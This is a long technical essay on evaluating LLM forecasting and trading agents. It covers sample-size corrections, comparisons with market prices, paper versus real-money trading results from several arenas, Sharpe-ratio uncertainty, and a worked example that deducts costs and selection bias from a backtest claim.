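Prophet Arena compares models directly with the market by scoring the market price as if it were another forecaster. Its organisers take events from live prediction markets and give every model the same news, collected by one search agent, along with the latest contract prices. Yang and colleagues found that models fell behind the market as an event's resolution approached, because they absorbed new information more slowly. GPT-5's lead of 0.003 Brier points over the market price is therefore an average over forecasts made at different times before the outcome.

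Leads over a good market are small by nature. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark built on Polymarket questions, puts the possible lead over a well-calibrated market at about 0.01 to 0.03 Brier points. For prices near 50%, the t-statistic of a lead is roughly

t = lead × √(number of independent questions) ÷ d

where d is the typical distance between forecast and price. If d is 10 points (0.10) and every forecast equals the true probability, the average lead is d², or 0.01. The lead is smaller if the forecasts move too far from the price, and larger if they do not move far enough.

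| True lead over the market | Independent questions needed for a t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.010 | 400 |
| 0.005 | 1,600 |
| 0.003 | 4,400 |

Questions with prices near 0 or 1 add less noise, but they also leave less room for a lead.

Most tournaments have fewer independent questions than they appear to. Prophet Arena's results cover 72,136 contracts, but these belong to only 1,367 events, an average of 53 each. If an event asks which team will win a championship, one surprise result changes the score on many contracts at once. The earlier correction for correlated strategies also works here. For n questions in groups of m, with an average correlation of ρ between the scores in a group, it becomes

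effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

| Correlation within an event (ρ) | Effective number of contracts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72,136 |
| 0.05 | about 20,100 |
| 0.2 | about 6,400 |
| 0.5 | about 2,700 |

If GPT-5's forecasts were typically 10 points from the price, it would take about 4,400 independent questions to show that its lead of 0.003 is real. The effective number of questions is higher than that at a correlation of 0.2 but lower at 0.5, so we can't tell from the headline count whether the lead is real. The events may also be linked to each other, which would lower the effective number further.

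The same problem affects ForecastBench's data questions. Paleka and colleagues note that about half of the questions in its original bank (3,220 of 6,402) came from one database of armed conflicts and followed two templates. Another 509 asked whether a share or other listed asset would rise, so a general market fall would decide many of them at once.

Questions about the same event can have linked outcomes, so an evaluator can group the questions by event and bootstrap the groups. A bootstrap draws many random samples from the data with replacement and recalculates the score for each one. Drawing single questions instead of groups treats them as independent and makes the intervals too narrow. Dominus's intervals for ForecastBench come from single questions, so intervals that account for the links would probably be wider for both Cassi and the superforecasters.

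### Gambling for first place

Linked questions also reward forecasters who gamble. Before the 2024 US election, the answers to many questions about 2025 depended on who would win. An honest forecaster would average over both results, but assuming one winner and answering every question accordingly gives a better chance of topping the leaderboard.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a series of coin flips. A hidden flip of a fair coin first sets the chance of heads for all later flips at either two thirds or one third. The table gives each forecaster's expected Brier score (lower is better).

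| Forecast for heads | Flips favour heads | Flips favour tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| Always 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| Always 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The honest forecast of 1/2 has the best average score, but with enough flips it never wins, because one of the two gamblers always scores better. In a contest with hundreds of entrants, some will make the right gamble by accident. It is unclear whether LLM forecasters gamble like this, because their answers to related questions are often too inconsistent to tell.

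Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with different forecast and resolution dates, so that no single event affects them all. A forecaster that leads in one period by gambling is unlikely to keep leading in the others. An evaluator with only one period can check whether a forecaster's lead comes from one group of linked questions.

Betting returns are even more sensitive to a single lucky result. In the University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI*, OpenAI's o3-mini gave Toronto's football club a 30% chance of winning when the market price implied 11%. Toronto won, and the bet paid about nine times the stake. The win is weak evidence of skill because it was only 2.7 times as likely under the model's forecast as under the market's.

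### How much of the score comes from the price

The simplest way to measure what the price contributes is to run the same model on the same questions with and without the price. ForecastBench does this with its own baseline models, which have no search tools. Dominus compared 2,916 pairs of results and found that the price improved the index on platform questions in 29 of 30 runs.

| Forecast on platform questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
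|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| Baseline models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's May 2026 entry | 76.6 |

Nearly all of the baseline models' score above 50 came from the price in the prompt, and they would have scored higher by repeating that price unchanged. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better than a copy of the price.

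The two copying scores differ because the price in the prompt is ten days old when forecasts are due. A system can gain 1.3 index points just by looking up the current price. Beating the older price is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill, and a fair test uses the price at the time of the forecast.

Dominus applied that stricter test to the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved platform questions. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the due-date price, and none was significantly better after correcting for the 527 tests. Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) came closest. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because others had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but the institute had singled out Cassi for its high score on largely the same questions, so luck may have contributed to its selection.

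Agreement with the market price does not prove that a model copied it. Good Judgment pointed to a model whose forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. But about half of the platform questions have prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster would agree with the market.

### Measuring what a model adds

Paleka and colleagues propose that benchmarks measure a forecaster's lead over the human crowd. The lead is the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's, so it shows whether the forecaster beats the market price. On a shared set of questions, the market's score is the same for everyone, so ranking forecasters by lead gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) confirmed that the two rankings were identical in 25 ForecastBench rounds.

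The lead can also hide useful information. A model that copies the price has a lead of zero and ranks above a model that scores slightly worse but knows something the market does not. A blend can reveal this knowledge:

1. Record the market price at the time of each forecast.
2. On earlier questions, find the weight w that gives the lowest Brier score for w × forecast + (1 − w) × price.
3. Apply the same weight to later questions and compare the blend with the price alone.

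If an agent's forecast only copies the market price, blending it with that price adds nothing at any weight. Testing the blend on later questions matters because a weight chosen and scored on the same questions nearly always seems to help.

In the earlier example, market prices are typically off by 3 points and the model's forecasts by 6, so the best blend puts 20% of the weight on the model. The average squared error from the true probability is 0.0009 for the market, 0.0036 for the model and 0.00072 for the blend. The blend therefore beats the market by 0.00018 Brier points, even though the model alone is worse than the market. By the t-statistic formula above, detecting an improvement that small would take about 22,000 independent questions, so a tournament would almost certainly miss it.

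Vaticinus, which develops forecasting systems, applied a related measure to 370,972 forecasts from July 2024 to May 2026. The measure is how much a model's forecast improves the average log score (the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome) of a prediction that already uses the price. After a correction for small samples, standard models added about 0.001, which is like raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 60% to 60.06%. Newer models added no more than older ones.

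In the July 2024 round, the same measure was about 0.09 for superforecasters, equivalent to moving from 60% to about 66%. This shows that forecasters can add information to these prices, but the result comes from only 23 people and 56 questions. Outside teams' systems, which had their own search and research tools, did modestly better than the standard models, though Vaticinus calls that result fragile. The near-zero figure for standard models therefore does not rule out an edge for a specialised agent. Its developer can test for one by recording the price with every forecast and publishing the blend's results on later questions.

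## Comparing paper accounts with real money

A forecasting tournament involves no orders. In a paper account, the agent places orders based on live prices, but a simulator determines how they fill. With real money, an order fills only if someone takes the other side.

| Situation | Paper account | Real account |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody offers the contract at the agent's price | Many simulators fill the order anyway | The exchange refuses the order or leaves it waiting |
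| The order is larger than the quantity on offer | Often a full fill at the quoted price | A partial fill or a worse average price |
| The order is large for the market | The price does not react | The price moves |
| Many users run the same agent | Every copy gets the same price | The copies compete for the same offers |
| A leveraged position loses value | The simulator's own rules apply | The exchange charges financing and closes the position when the collateral runs low |

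Each of these differences usually makes the paper result better than the real one, so a loss on paper is stronger evidence than a gain.

### Six models with $10,000 each

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let six language models trade with real money on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Each model started with $10,000 and made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. It could search the web, keep notes and put up to 15% of its account into one market. From 9 February, the same models also traded with real money on Polymarket.

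| Model | Kalshi trades | Kalshi return by 14 February | Kalshi return by 9 March | Polymarket trades | Polymarket return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −7.2% | −16.0% | 95 | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | −4.4% | −20.0% | 18 | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −11.9% | −20.5% | 127 | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −7.2% | −25.9% | 86 | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −25.3% | −30.5% | 155 | −1.81% |
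| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −26.8% | −30.8% | 0 | 0.00% |

All six models lost money on Kalshi, both before and after 14 February. Together they lost $14,368 in 2,916 trades, an average of $4.93 a trade. Trading costs could explain much of this. Zhang and colleagues put typical spreads at 2 to 5 cents. With a 3-cent spread, a contract worth 50 cents costs 51.5 cents to buy, which is 3% above the mid-price. At that rate, an agent whose forecasts were exactly as good as the market's would lose $4.93 on average on a $164 trade. Separating the effect of poor forecasts from that of costs would require knowing the size and quoted spread of every trade.

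The share of settled positions that made money ranged from 15.4% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 51.9% for Grok 4.20. These rates are hard to interpret without the purchase prices, because a trader who buys at 20 cents makes money overall by winning 30% of the time.

On Kalshi, the models could trade 29 series of markets, five of them on weather, but weather markets made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions. The losses are therefore weak evidence about how the models would trade markets on politics or economic data.

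### Valuing positions at the bid

Zhang and colleagues valued open positions at the bid. If an agent spends $1,500 on 3,000 contracts at 50 cents each when the best bid is 48 cents, the position is worth $1,440 at the bid, so the account immediately shows a $60 loss. The loss would be $30 at the mid-price of 49 cents and zero at the purchase price.

Valuing open positions at the bid price is right for an agent that plans to sell before the event, but too low for one that holds until settlement, when contracts pay out without a sale. The choice of valuation rule matters most in short tests, where most positions are still open at the end. An evaluator comparing two accounts should check that both use the same rule.

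### Refused orders

The models could not leave limit orders waiting, so each order either traded at once or failed. According to Zhang and colleagues, the exchanges frequently refused live orders because no contracts were available at the model's price. This affected sales as well as purchases, so a model could try to exit a losing position and fail.

The refused orders were probably better than average, like the unfilled limit orders described earlier. The models saw prices from the start of each decision cycle, so other traders could take a cheap offer while a model was still deciding. A paper account that fills everything would still get those trades.

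Four newer models ran on paper from 6 to 9 March, with simulated money and unconditional fills.

| Model | Kalshi return | Kalshi trades | Polymarket return | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +1.22% | 5 | −0.02% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.11% | 46 | −10.06% | 59 |
| GLM-5 | −4.09% | 12 | +0.30% | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00% | 0 | +6.02% | 76 |

Gemini's 6.02% was the best return in the experiment, but it is very weak evidence. It was the best of eight results over three days, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that market movements alone could produce differences of about 5% in that time. The paper and live groups also can't be compared with each other, because they used different models, dates and fill rules.

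### Why Polymarket's losses were smaller

The live models lost an average of 1.1% on Polymarket. Zhang and colleagues report an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks, which looks too high. The account balances imply an average Kalshi loss of about 11% between 14 February and 9 March, and the five days before that, from 9 February, are unlikely to explain the difference.

Even a gap of 10 points does not measure a difference in trading costs, because the models chose from a fixed list of markets on Kalshi but could search the whole exchange on Polymarket. They also traded much less on Polymarket, making about 17 trades a day in total compared with 51 on Kalshi. If the Polymarket accounts also started with $10,000, the loss per trade was about $1.42, less than a third of the Kalshi figure. The smaller loss could be due to better market selection, lower trading costs, smaller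 trades or luck.

Grok 4.1 Fast ranked first of the six by Polymarket return because it never traded and every account that did trade lost money.

To compare costs on the two exchanges, researchers would have to give the same agent the same questions on both and record the quotes for each order.

### A fleet that paid 2.3% per trade

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* covers far more accounts. In the first of its two fleets, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 vaults, which are accounts that an agent trades for its owner. The agents all ran the same Qwen model and traded twelve memecoins, tokens that started as jokes and have no business behind them, for 21 days in February and March 2026.

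Each swap of one token for another cost 2.3%, 46 times a flat charge of 5 basis points. Swapping into another token and back cost about 4.5%, and swapping the whole account 30 times would halve its value even if prices didn't move. The median vault finished with about 49% of its starting value, and 16.2% of vaults made a profit.

The organisers also eliminated the weakest token from time to time, so the fee was not the only cause. The median overstates the total loss, since users withdrew 92% of the cryptocurrency they had deposited. The larger accounts probably lost a smaller share, or their owners took the money out sooner.

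The vaults also bought the same tokens. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour, with a peak of 441 purchases a minute. These tokens trade in automated pools, where every purchase raises the price for the next buyer. A paper test of one vault would have shown a purchase at the quoted price, leaving out the effect of the other 1,543 buyers on that price.

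Selling was also clustered. The study counted 3,878 cases, about 185 a day, in which at least ten vaults sold within ten minutes. The average overlap between two vaults' holdings rose from 0.30 to 0.47 over the run, on a scale where 1 means identical holdings. Some overlap is inevitable with only twelve tokens, but that does not explain the increase.

Purchases and sales partly offset each other, which limits the effect on prices. About 93% of trades fell in five-minute windows that contained both. The study does not estimate how much of the vaults' losses came from crowding.

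Agents in the second fleet saw a short list of coins that included the day's top three gainers. They bought the third-ranked gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was nearly identical but not on the list. Agents that look independent may therefore trade together because their software shows them the same few assets.

### A paper fleet that lost without slippage

The second fleet traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange, from June to August 2026. Its users created between 500 and 599 agents, most of them with $10,000 paper accounts. The simulator was generous in three ways:

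- Orders filled at the live price with no slippage.
- Positions paid no funding.
- The simulator liquidated positions (closed them by force when the collateral ran low) about twice as late as the real exchange would have.

The simulated fee changed twice during the run, so the study recalculated all results at a single rate of 5.5 bp for each purchase or sale. At that rate, the fleet of agents lost $217,000 between 8 June and 26 July. Without fees, it would still have lost $148,000, so fees account for about a third of the loss.

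These two figures also let us estimate the cost of the missing slippage. The $69,000 difference comes from a fee of 5.5 bp, so each basis point costs about $12,500 and the agents must have traded about $125 million. Slippage of 5 bp per trade would have raised the loss from $217,000 to about $280,000. Even without any costs, the average trade would have had to be about 12 bp better for the agents to break even.

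Late liquidation may matter more. Only 3.2% of closed positions ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74% of the gross loss. On the real exchange, some positions that fell and then recovered would have been closed at the bottom.

The study compares the agents with 1,961 human traders on the same exchange, using a four-day window in August.

| | Agents | Human traders |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades that made money | 41% of 353 | 50% of 16,009 |
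| Median return per completed trade | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Median holding time | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| Purchases as a share of new positions | about 78% | about 60% |
| Accounts ahead over the week | 15% | 53% |

Positions opened on the same day rise and fall together, and the study found that ignoring this makes its confidence intervals about 2.5 times too narrow. Correcting for it raises the standard error of the 41% from 2.6 points to about 6.5 and lowers the t-statistic of the 9-point gap from about 3.5 to about 1.4. The agents also bet on rising prices more often, so a few days of falling prices would hurt them more.

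The comparison has other flaws. The human traders paid real costs, which makes the agents look better, but they came from a leaderboard that may include too many successful traders, which would make the agents look worse. The recalculated loss over seven weeks is better evidence against the agents than the four-day win rate.

Some users in this fleet traded real money, with 5,035 fills on positions of $14 to $2,000. The study analysed these together with the paper accounts, so it does not show how the same agents' paper and real results differed.

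### Alpha Arena

Alpha Arena is a public contest run by the US research lab nof1. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese-language account of its two seasons, explains that each model trades real money without human intervention while the public can follow its profits and losses. In the first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models traded cryptocurrency on Hyperliquid with $10,000 each. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports the final balances.

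| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −45.6% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −57.9% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −58.7% |

The average return was −29.5%. The fills were real, so the balances include fees and slippage, but they do not show how large those costs were. Without each model's total fees and number of trades, a reader cannot tell whether GPT-5 predicted badly or traded too often.

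nof1's founder, Jay Zhang, said that the lab had deliberately made the task hard. The models received only numerical price data, which language models handle poorly, and had few assets and actions to choose from. The losses may therefore understate what the models could do with news or better tools. For the next season, Zhang planned to test several prompts at once and different versions of each model, which also gives luck more chances to produce an impressive winner.

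### Live prices without real orders

Several benchmarks are called live although they place no real orders. *CLQT* notes that LiveTradeBench, AI-Trader and Agent Market Arena (the benchmark in *When Agents Trade*) all leave out trading costs. Trading in a real account always incurs these costs, so these results belong with paper trading, though using live prices protects them from leakage.

In the backtest, one of CLQT's two tracks, five models each managed $1 million from June 2025 to June 2026, rebalancing every two weeks with costs included. They beat most of the defensive benchmarks, such as bonds and the 60/40 mix, but did not clearly beat the S&P 500, which gained 27%. One configuration had a Sharpe ratio of 9.82, but it had completed only 5 of its 26 rounds.

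The second track ran six newer models on a broker's paper account for 18 trading days in June and July 2026. The study leaves out the returns as only indicative and compares the agents' decisions instead. In both tracks, the agents were more consistent in trading in the direction of their signals than in justifying the size of their trades in their written analysis. A short test can detect this pattern because every decision is an observation.

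Running the agents live also exposed faults that a backtest would miss. When some agents failed to produce a valid decision, the software silently kept their old holdings, so the failures looked like decisions not to trade. On another day, a broker connection failed and interrupted six sessions.

CLQT checked its commission and spread assumptions against the paper fills. This is a useful test of the software, but it compares one simulation with another. The paper fills included no market impact, so they could not test that part of the cost model.

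CLQT also suggests treating a backtest as possibly contaminated if its Sharpe ratio is more than 0.2 above the live one. For a one-year backtest and an 18-day live test, the difference between the two ratios has a standard error of about 3.9, so an agent with an uncontaminated backtest would fail this check almost half the time.

The paper account that Jia and colleagues ran gained 34.5%, but it ran without its language model, so the gain cannot support a claim about AI trading. The developers also changed the execution rules during the run, and early versions could trade on borrowed money, so the gain does not reflect one fixed strategy.

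### The newest models

Models released in autumn 2026 appear to have no published real-money trading record yet. In the closest test, models ran businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Andon Labs gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, much as Grok 4.1 Fast led on Polymarket without trading.

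This is weak evidence about trading, and 77 hours is very short for a new business. The trading losses in the other trials come from older models, so they do not show that the newest ones would also lose money. A developer who claims that a newer model trades profitably still has to show it with new data.

### How long a live test must run

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* resampled returns to measure how uncertain a run's Sharpe ratio is. For runs of about a year, the median 95% interval was 3.9 wide, or a standard error of about 1. The error is larger for shorter tests, by the square-root rule described earlier.

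| Test | Length | Standard error of the Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction Arena, paper models | 3 days | 11 |
| Alpha Arena, first season | 16 days | 4.8 |
| Memecoin vaults | 21 days | 4.2 |
| CLQT, paper account | 18 trading days | 3.7 |
| Prediction Arena, Kalshi | 57 days | 2.5 |
| Jia and colleagues' paper account | 5.5 months | 1.5 |
| Any one-year test | 1 year | 1.0 |

A Sharpe ratio of 1 is good for a real strategy, but a strategy that good would still have a negative ratio in about 42% of 16-day contests.

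Rearranging the rule gives the length needed to reach a t-statistic of 2. The first results column shows the length that gives the agent a 50% chance of reaching it, and the second shows the length for an 80% chance.

| True Sharpe ratio | Even chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 3 | 5 months | 11 months |

These figures apply to a single account and one planned test. To test a lead over an index, an evaluator should use the ratio of the average lead to its standard deviation. If an agent beats the index by an average of 5% a year and the standard deviation of that lead is 15%, the ratio is 0.33, and the test needs 36 years of results to have an even chance of detecting the lead.

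For prediction markets, the number of independent bets matters more than the number of days. The result of a 50-cent contract varies by about 50 cents, so detecting an edge of 2 cents takes (2 × 50 ÷ 2)² = 2,500 independent bets. An edge of 5 cents takes 400. Prediction Arena's six live models had a total of 700 settled positions on Kalshi, and many depended on the weather in the same few cities.

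Grok 4.20's record there shows how much the end date can matter. On 6 February its account was up 15.5%, after 17 days of correct predictions on weather and financial markets. Five days later it lost 9% in one session, when several related positions settled against it. By 9 March it was down 20%, a loss that a 25-day test would have missed.

Small set-up details add more noise. In the paper fleet, groups of agents with identical instructions finished about $3,500 apart. In one case, moving an agent's schedule by 15 minutes turned a $21 gain into an $88 loss.

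Live tests also cannot be repeated. LiveTradeBench ran for 50 days, and no model released later can trade those days under the same conditions. New models need a new test, run alongside an older model or a simple trading rule to show how hard the period was.

### Reading a contest's winner

The correction for selection also applies to contest winners. In Alpha Arena, Qwen3 Max finished 1.5 standard deviations above the average of the six models. The best of six draws from the same normal distribution is on average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, so Qwen3 Max's result is roughly what luck alone would produce.

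Other tests have also found few clear differences between models. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* includes a replay of 416 real trading situations, in which three leading models scored within about 1 basis point of each other, though one cost 25 times as much to run as the cheapest. In *LiveOption* (2026), which tests agents on options (contracts whose value depends on the price of another asset), typical returns were negative in every task. Only the largest gap between models in the company earnings task remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

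### What a few weeks of real trading can measure

A real-money test too short to measure skill can still measure execution costs. The evaluator copies each of the agent's real orders to a paper account at the same moment and compares the two fills. Both accounts face the same market, so market movements cancel out in the comparison.

If real fills are 10 bp worse on average than paper fills, and the difference has a standard deviation of 30 bp across orders, the evaluator needs (2 × 30 ÷ 10)² = 36 orders to detect the cost with a t-statistic of 2. Detecting an average trading profit of 10 bp with the same t-statistic would take 1,600 independent trades if results have a standard deviation of 200 bp across trades.

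The comparison should run order by order, with all decisions based on the real account. Otherwise the two accounts will hold different positions after the first refused order, and later differences will reflect luck as well as execution. The evaluator should also log every refused or partially filled order and what the price did afterwards, since this shows whether the missed trades were the profitable ones. Market impact is the one cost this method cannot measure on a small account, so it still has to be estimated with the formula.

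## Adding up the discounts in one worked example

The claim in this example is invented. A developer reports that an LLM agent beat its index by 40 percentage points in a one-year backtest. The agent manages $2.5 million, holds ten stocks in equal amounts and replaces all of them every week. Each stock has a daily volatility of 2% and a daily volume of $100 million. The index is a mix of funds that matches the agent's exposure to the market and to known styles, so none of the 40 points comes from that exposure. The agent's lead over the index has a standard deviation of 20% a year. The developer tried 20 configurations (combinations of model, prompt and settings) and reported the best.

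The lead has a Sharpe ratio of 40 ÷ 20 = 2.0, which is typical of published claims. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on LLM trading. Only 13 gave a usable Sharpe ratio in their abstract or conclusion, and the median was 2.0. The median test window was 12 months. Of the 75 papers with a trading test, five deducted costs, controlled for leakage and counted the tries.

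### Deducting the costs

| Step | Calculation | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in the backtest | | 40.00 |
| Filling at the next open | 52 × 10 bp | −5.20 |
| Spread and fees | 52 × 12 bp | −6.24 |
| Market impact | 52 × 2 × 10 bp | −10.40 |
| Lead after costs | | 18.16 |

The backtest filled each Friday's orders at the closing price that produced the signal. Re-pricing them at Monday's open makes each week's trades 10 bp worse on average. The agent also pays half of a 10 bp spread and a 1 bp fee on each trade, or 12 bp per round trip. Each order is 0.25% of the stock's daily volume, so the square-root formula gives an impact of 10 bp per side. Model calls hardly matter at this size, since 52 decisions at 50 cents each cost $26 a year.

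The 10 bp for the open is the least certain of these figures. The headline rule in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* lost about 39 bp a trade when the test used publication times and next-open fills. At that rate, the first deduction would be 20 points, and only about 3 points would remain after all the costs.

The impact charge is probably too high. On average, an order pays about two thirds of its final impact, which would reduce the deduction to 6.9 points and leave 21.6. The example uses the full charge because these stocks may react more strongly than the formula's standard constant implies.

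### Deductions that overlap

An evaluator who adds up every discount in the earlier sections will count some of them twice, most likely delay in this example. The agent decides after Friday's close, so the price movement up to Monday's open is the cost of its delay. Deducting 10 bp for the open and another 10 bp for latency would count the same movement twice and cut the lead to 13 points. Only a delay after the market opens is an extra cost.

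The spread can also overlap with the opening price. The example assumes that the agent's orders arrive just after the opening auction. If the agent traded in the auction instead, there would be no spread charge and the lead would be 23.4 points.

An evaluator also counts the same discount twice by applying the full impact formula to a replay that already fills large orders at successively worse prices, or by halving the Sharpe ratio and then deflating it for the number of tries.

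A faulty cost model can cause a larger error than double counting. The harshest cost setting in *CLQT* charged about 527 bp per rebalancing round, which would cost the agent in the example 274 percentage points a year. *CLQT* describes that charge as implausible and keeps its lower setting.

### Testing what is left

After costs, the lead has a Sharpe ratio of 18.16 ÷ 20 = 0.91. By the formula for the best of N unskilled tries, the best of 20 configurations tested over one year should have a ratio of about 1.9, and it would beat 0.91 about 98% of the time. The lead's deflated Sharpe ratio is 16%, below the 95% pass mark.

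With 20 tries, a strategy passes only if its ratio times the square root of the number of years reaches about 1.9 + 1.64 = 3.54. At a ratio of 0.91, that takes about 15 years of data.

The developer could shorten the wait by freezing the agent and testing it once on new data. *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) gives the minimum track record length for a single strategy. For a measured Sharpe ratio of 0.91 with normally distributed daily returns, it is 3.3 years. Occasional large losses lengthen it, and with the skewed monthly returns in one of the paper's tables it would be about 4.3 years.

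An agent that fails a test may still have an edge. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) tested a well-documented type of trend-following strategy on 39 funds. The strategy gained 55% over nine years of later data, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.49, but its 95% interval still included zero.

The same study shows why the deflated Sharpe ratio test is worth running. An LLM search produced about 100 strategies, and the best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 from 2017 to 2021. Its deflated Sharpe ratio was 86%, just short of passing. From 2022 to 2025 its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, compared with 0.60 for an equal-weight portfolio.

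The 16% is also not the chance that the agent has skill, because that chance depends on how common skilled agents are. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd) lists five common errors, including a similar one, confusing p-values with the probability that an investment works.

### Why costs come before the selection test

An evaluator can subtract the three costs in any order and get the same total. The selection test has to come after them, because a return can pass that test even if nobody could have earned it.

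| Configurations tried | Deflated ratio before costs | Deflated ratio after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 82% |
| 20 | 54% | 16% |

With a single configuration, the claim passes the test at 95% before costs are deducted but fails after. Someone who ran the test first and deducted the costs later would wrongly report that an 18-point lead had passed.

Costs also change which configuration is best. Suppose another of the 20 configurations trades monthly and beat the index by 30 points before costs. At the same 42 bp per round trip, its costs are 5 points a year, which leaves 25 points, more than the reported configuration has after costs. In the volatile market tested in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, the policy that ranked first with near-ideal fills ranked sixth under the default settings. The developer should therefore subtract costs from the returns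 of all 20 configurations before choosing one.

The count of 20 depends on how the developer chose the result to report. If each configuration ran with five random seeds and the developer reported the best single run, the count is up to 100, and the best result expected from luck alone rises from 1.9 to 2.5. Xu and colleagues point out that FinMem, an agent with layered memory, uses the risk setting that earned the highest return during the test itself. Its five repeated trials do not correct for that choice.

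A complete log can make the bar very high. Dehkordi and colleagues had recorded 545 trials when they evaluated their planned strategies over 139 days, which put their bar at a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized. That is probably too strict, because most of those trials were not trading strategies, but a developer with no log can't show what the right bar would be.

### Why leakage ends the calculation

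The calculation so far assumes that the model did not know the outcomes. Suppose the backtest ran from January to December and the model came out at the end of August. Then only the last four months count. If the agent earned its lead evenly over the year, its ratio after costs is still 0.91, but the expected best ratio from 20 unskilled tries over four months is 3.3. The evaluator can't count the other eight months at a reduced weight, because their profit may have come from memory.

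The other checks do not catch leakage either. Gençay planted a strategy with access to the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio after trading costs was 34.7 in the design period and 51.5 in the later period, and its deflated ratio was 100%. Testing on the later period did not expose the leak because the strategy had access to future returns there too. A two-digit Sharpe ratio is a clear warning of leakage, but a small leak could produce the 2.0 in this claim without looking suspicious.

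### Ten times the money, or a tenth of the trading

The table repeats the calculation for a $25 million account and for an agent that replaces its portfolio 5.2 times a year instead of 52. Both columns assume the lead before costs stays at 40 points.

| | Original claim | Ten times the money | A tenth of the turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling at the next open | −5.20 | −5.20 | −0.52 |
| Spread and fees | −6.24 | −6.24 | −0.62 |
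| Market impact | −10.40 | −32.89 | −1.04 |
| Lead after costs | 18.16 | −4.33 | 37.82 |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.91 | −0.22 | 1.89 |
| Deflated ratio, 20 tries | 16% | 2% | 50% |

The larger account trails the index because each order is now 2.5% of daily volume, which raises its impact from 10 to 32 bp per side. The lead over the index reaches zero at about 7.5 times the original account, or $19 million. The dollar profit peaks at a smaller size, about $8 million, where the lead is 9.5 points. The larger orders also might not fill completely. rta-bench-1 caps each order at 1% of daily volume, which would leave 60% of each one unfilled.

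The low-turnover version keeps nearly all of its lead but still only matches what luck would produce from 20 tries. At that ratio, it would need about 3.5 years of data to pass. Assuming that it keeps all 40 points is also generous, because an agent that trades on weekly signals would act on older information. It beats the original after costs as long as it keeps more than about 20 of the 40 points.

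### What to ask the claimant for

Zhang proposes that every paper report six things: the test dates and number of assets, the model and its training cutoff, the trading costs and the break-even cost, the number of configurations searched, a statistic corrected for that number, and a comparison with a suitable benchmark. In the example, the break-even cost is 40 percentage points ÷ 52 round trips, or 77 bp per round trip, and the estimated cost is 42 bp. The checklist below adds the records an evaluator needs to verify such figures.

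The defaults disfavour the claimant, who can replace any of them by supplying the record. Most are judgements based on the earlier sections. The default cost for large stocks comes from rta-bench-1, which charges 5 bp plus a tenth of the overnight price gap on every fill. The 20 bp for smaller stocks is the top of the range that Zhang found in papers that use a flat rate. The 13 points for repeated runs is about twice the standard deviation of the gap between two rta-bench-1 runs that differ only in the random seed.

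| Ask for | Default if the answer is missing |
|---|---|
| Every order, with decision time, arrival time and fill price | Fills at the first open after the decision. If there are no trades to re-price, deduct 10 bp per round trip, or 40 bp for an agent that trades on news |
| Turnover | The agent replaces its whole portfolio at every decision |
| Spread and fees charged | 5 bp plus a tenth of the overnight gap per trade in large US stocks, 20 bp in smaller ones. In prediction markets, the ask price plus the exchange's fee |
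| Capital that the claim covers, and order sizes | The claim covers only the amount tested. For larger amounts, use the square-root formula with a constant of 1 and fill at most 1% of daily volume |
| Share of limit orders that filled | An order fills only when the price trades through its limit |
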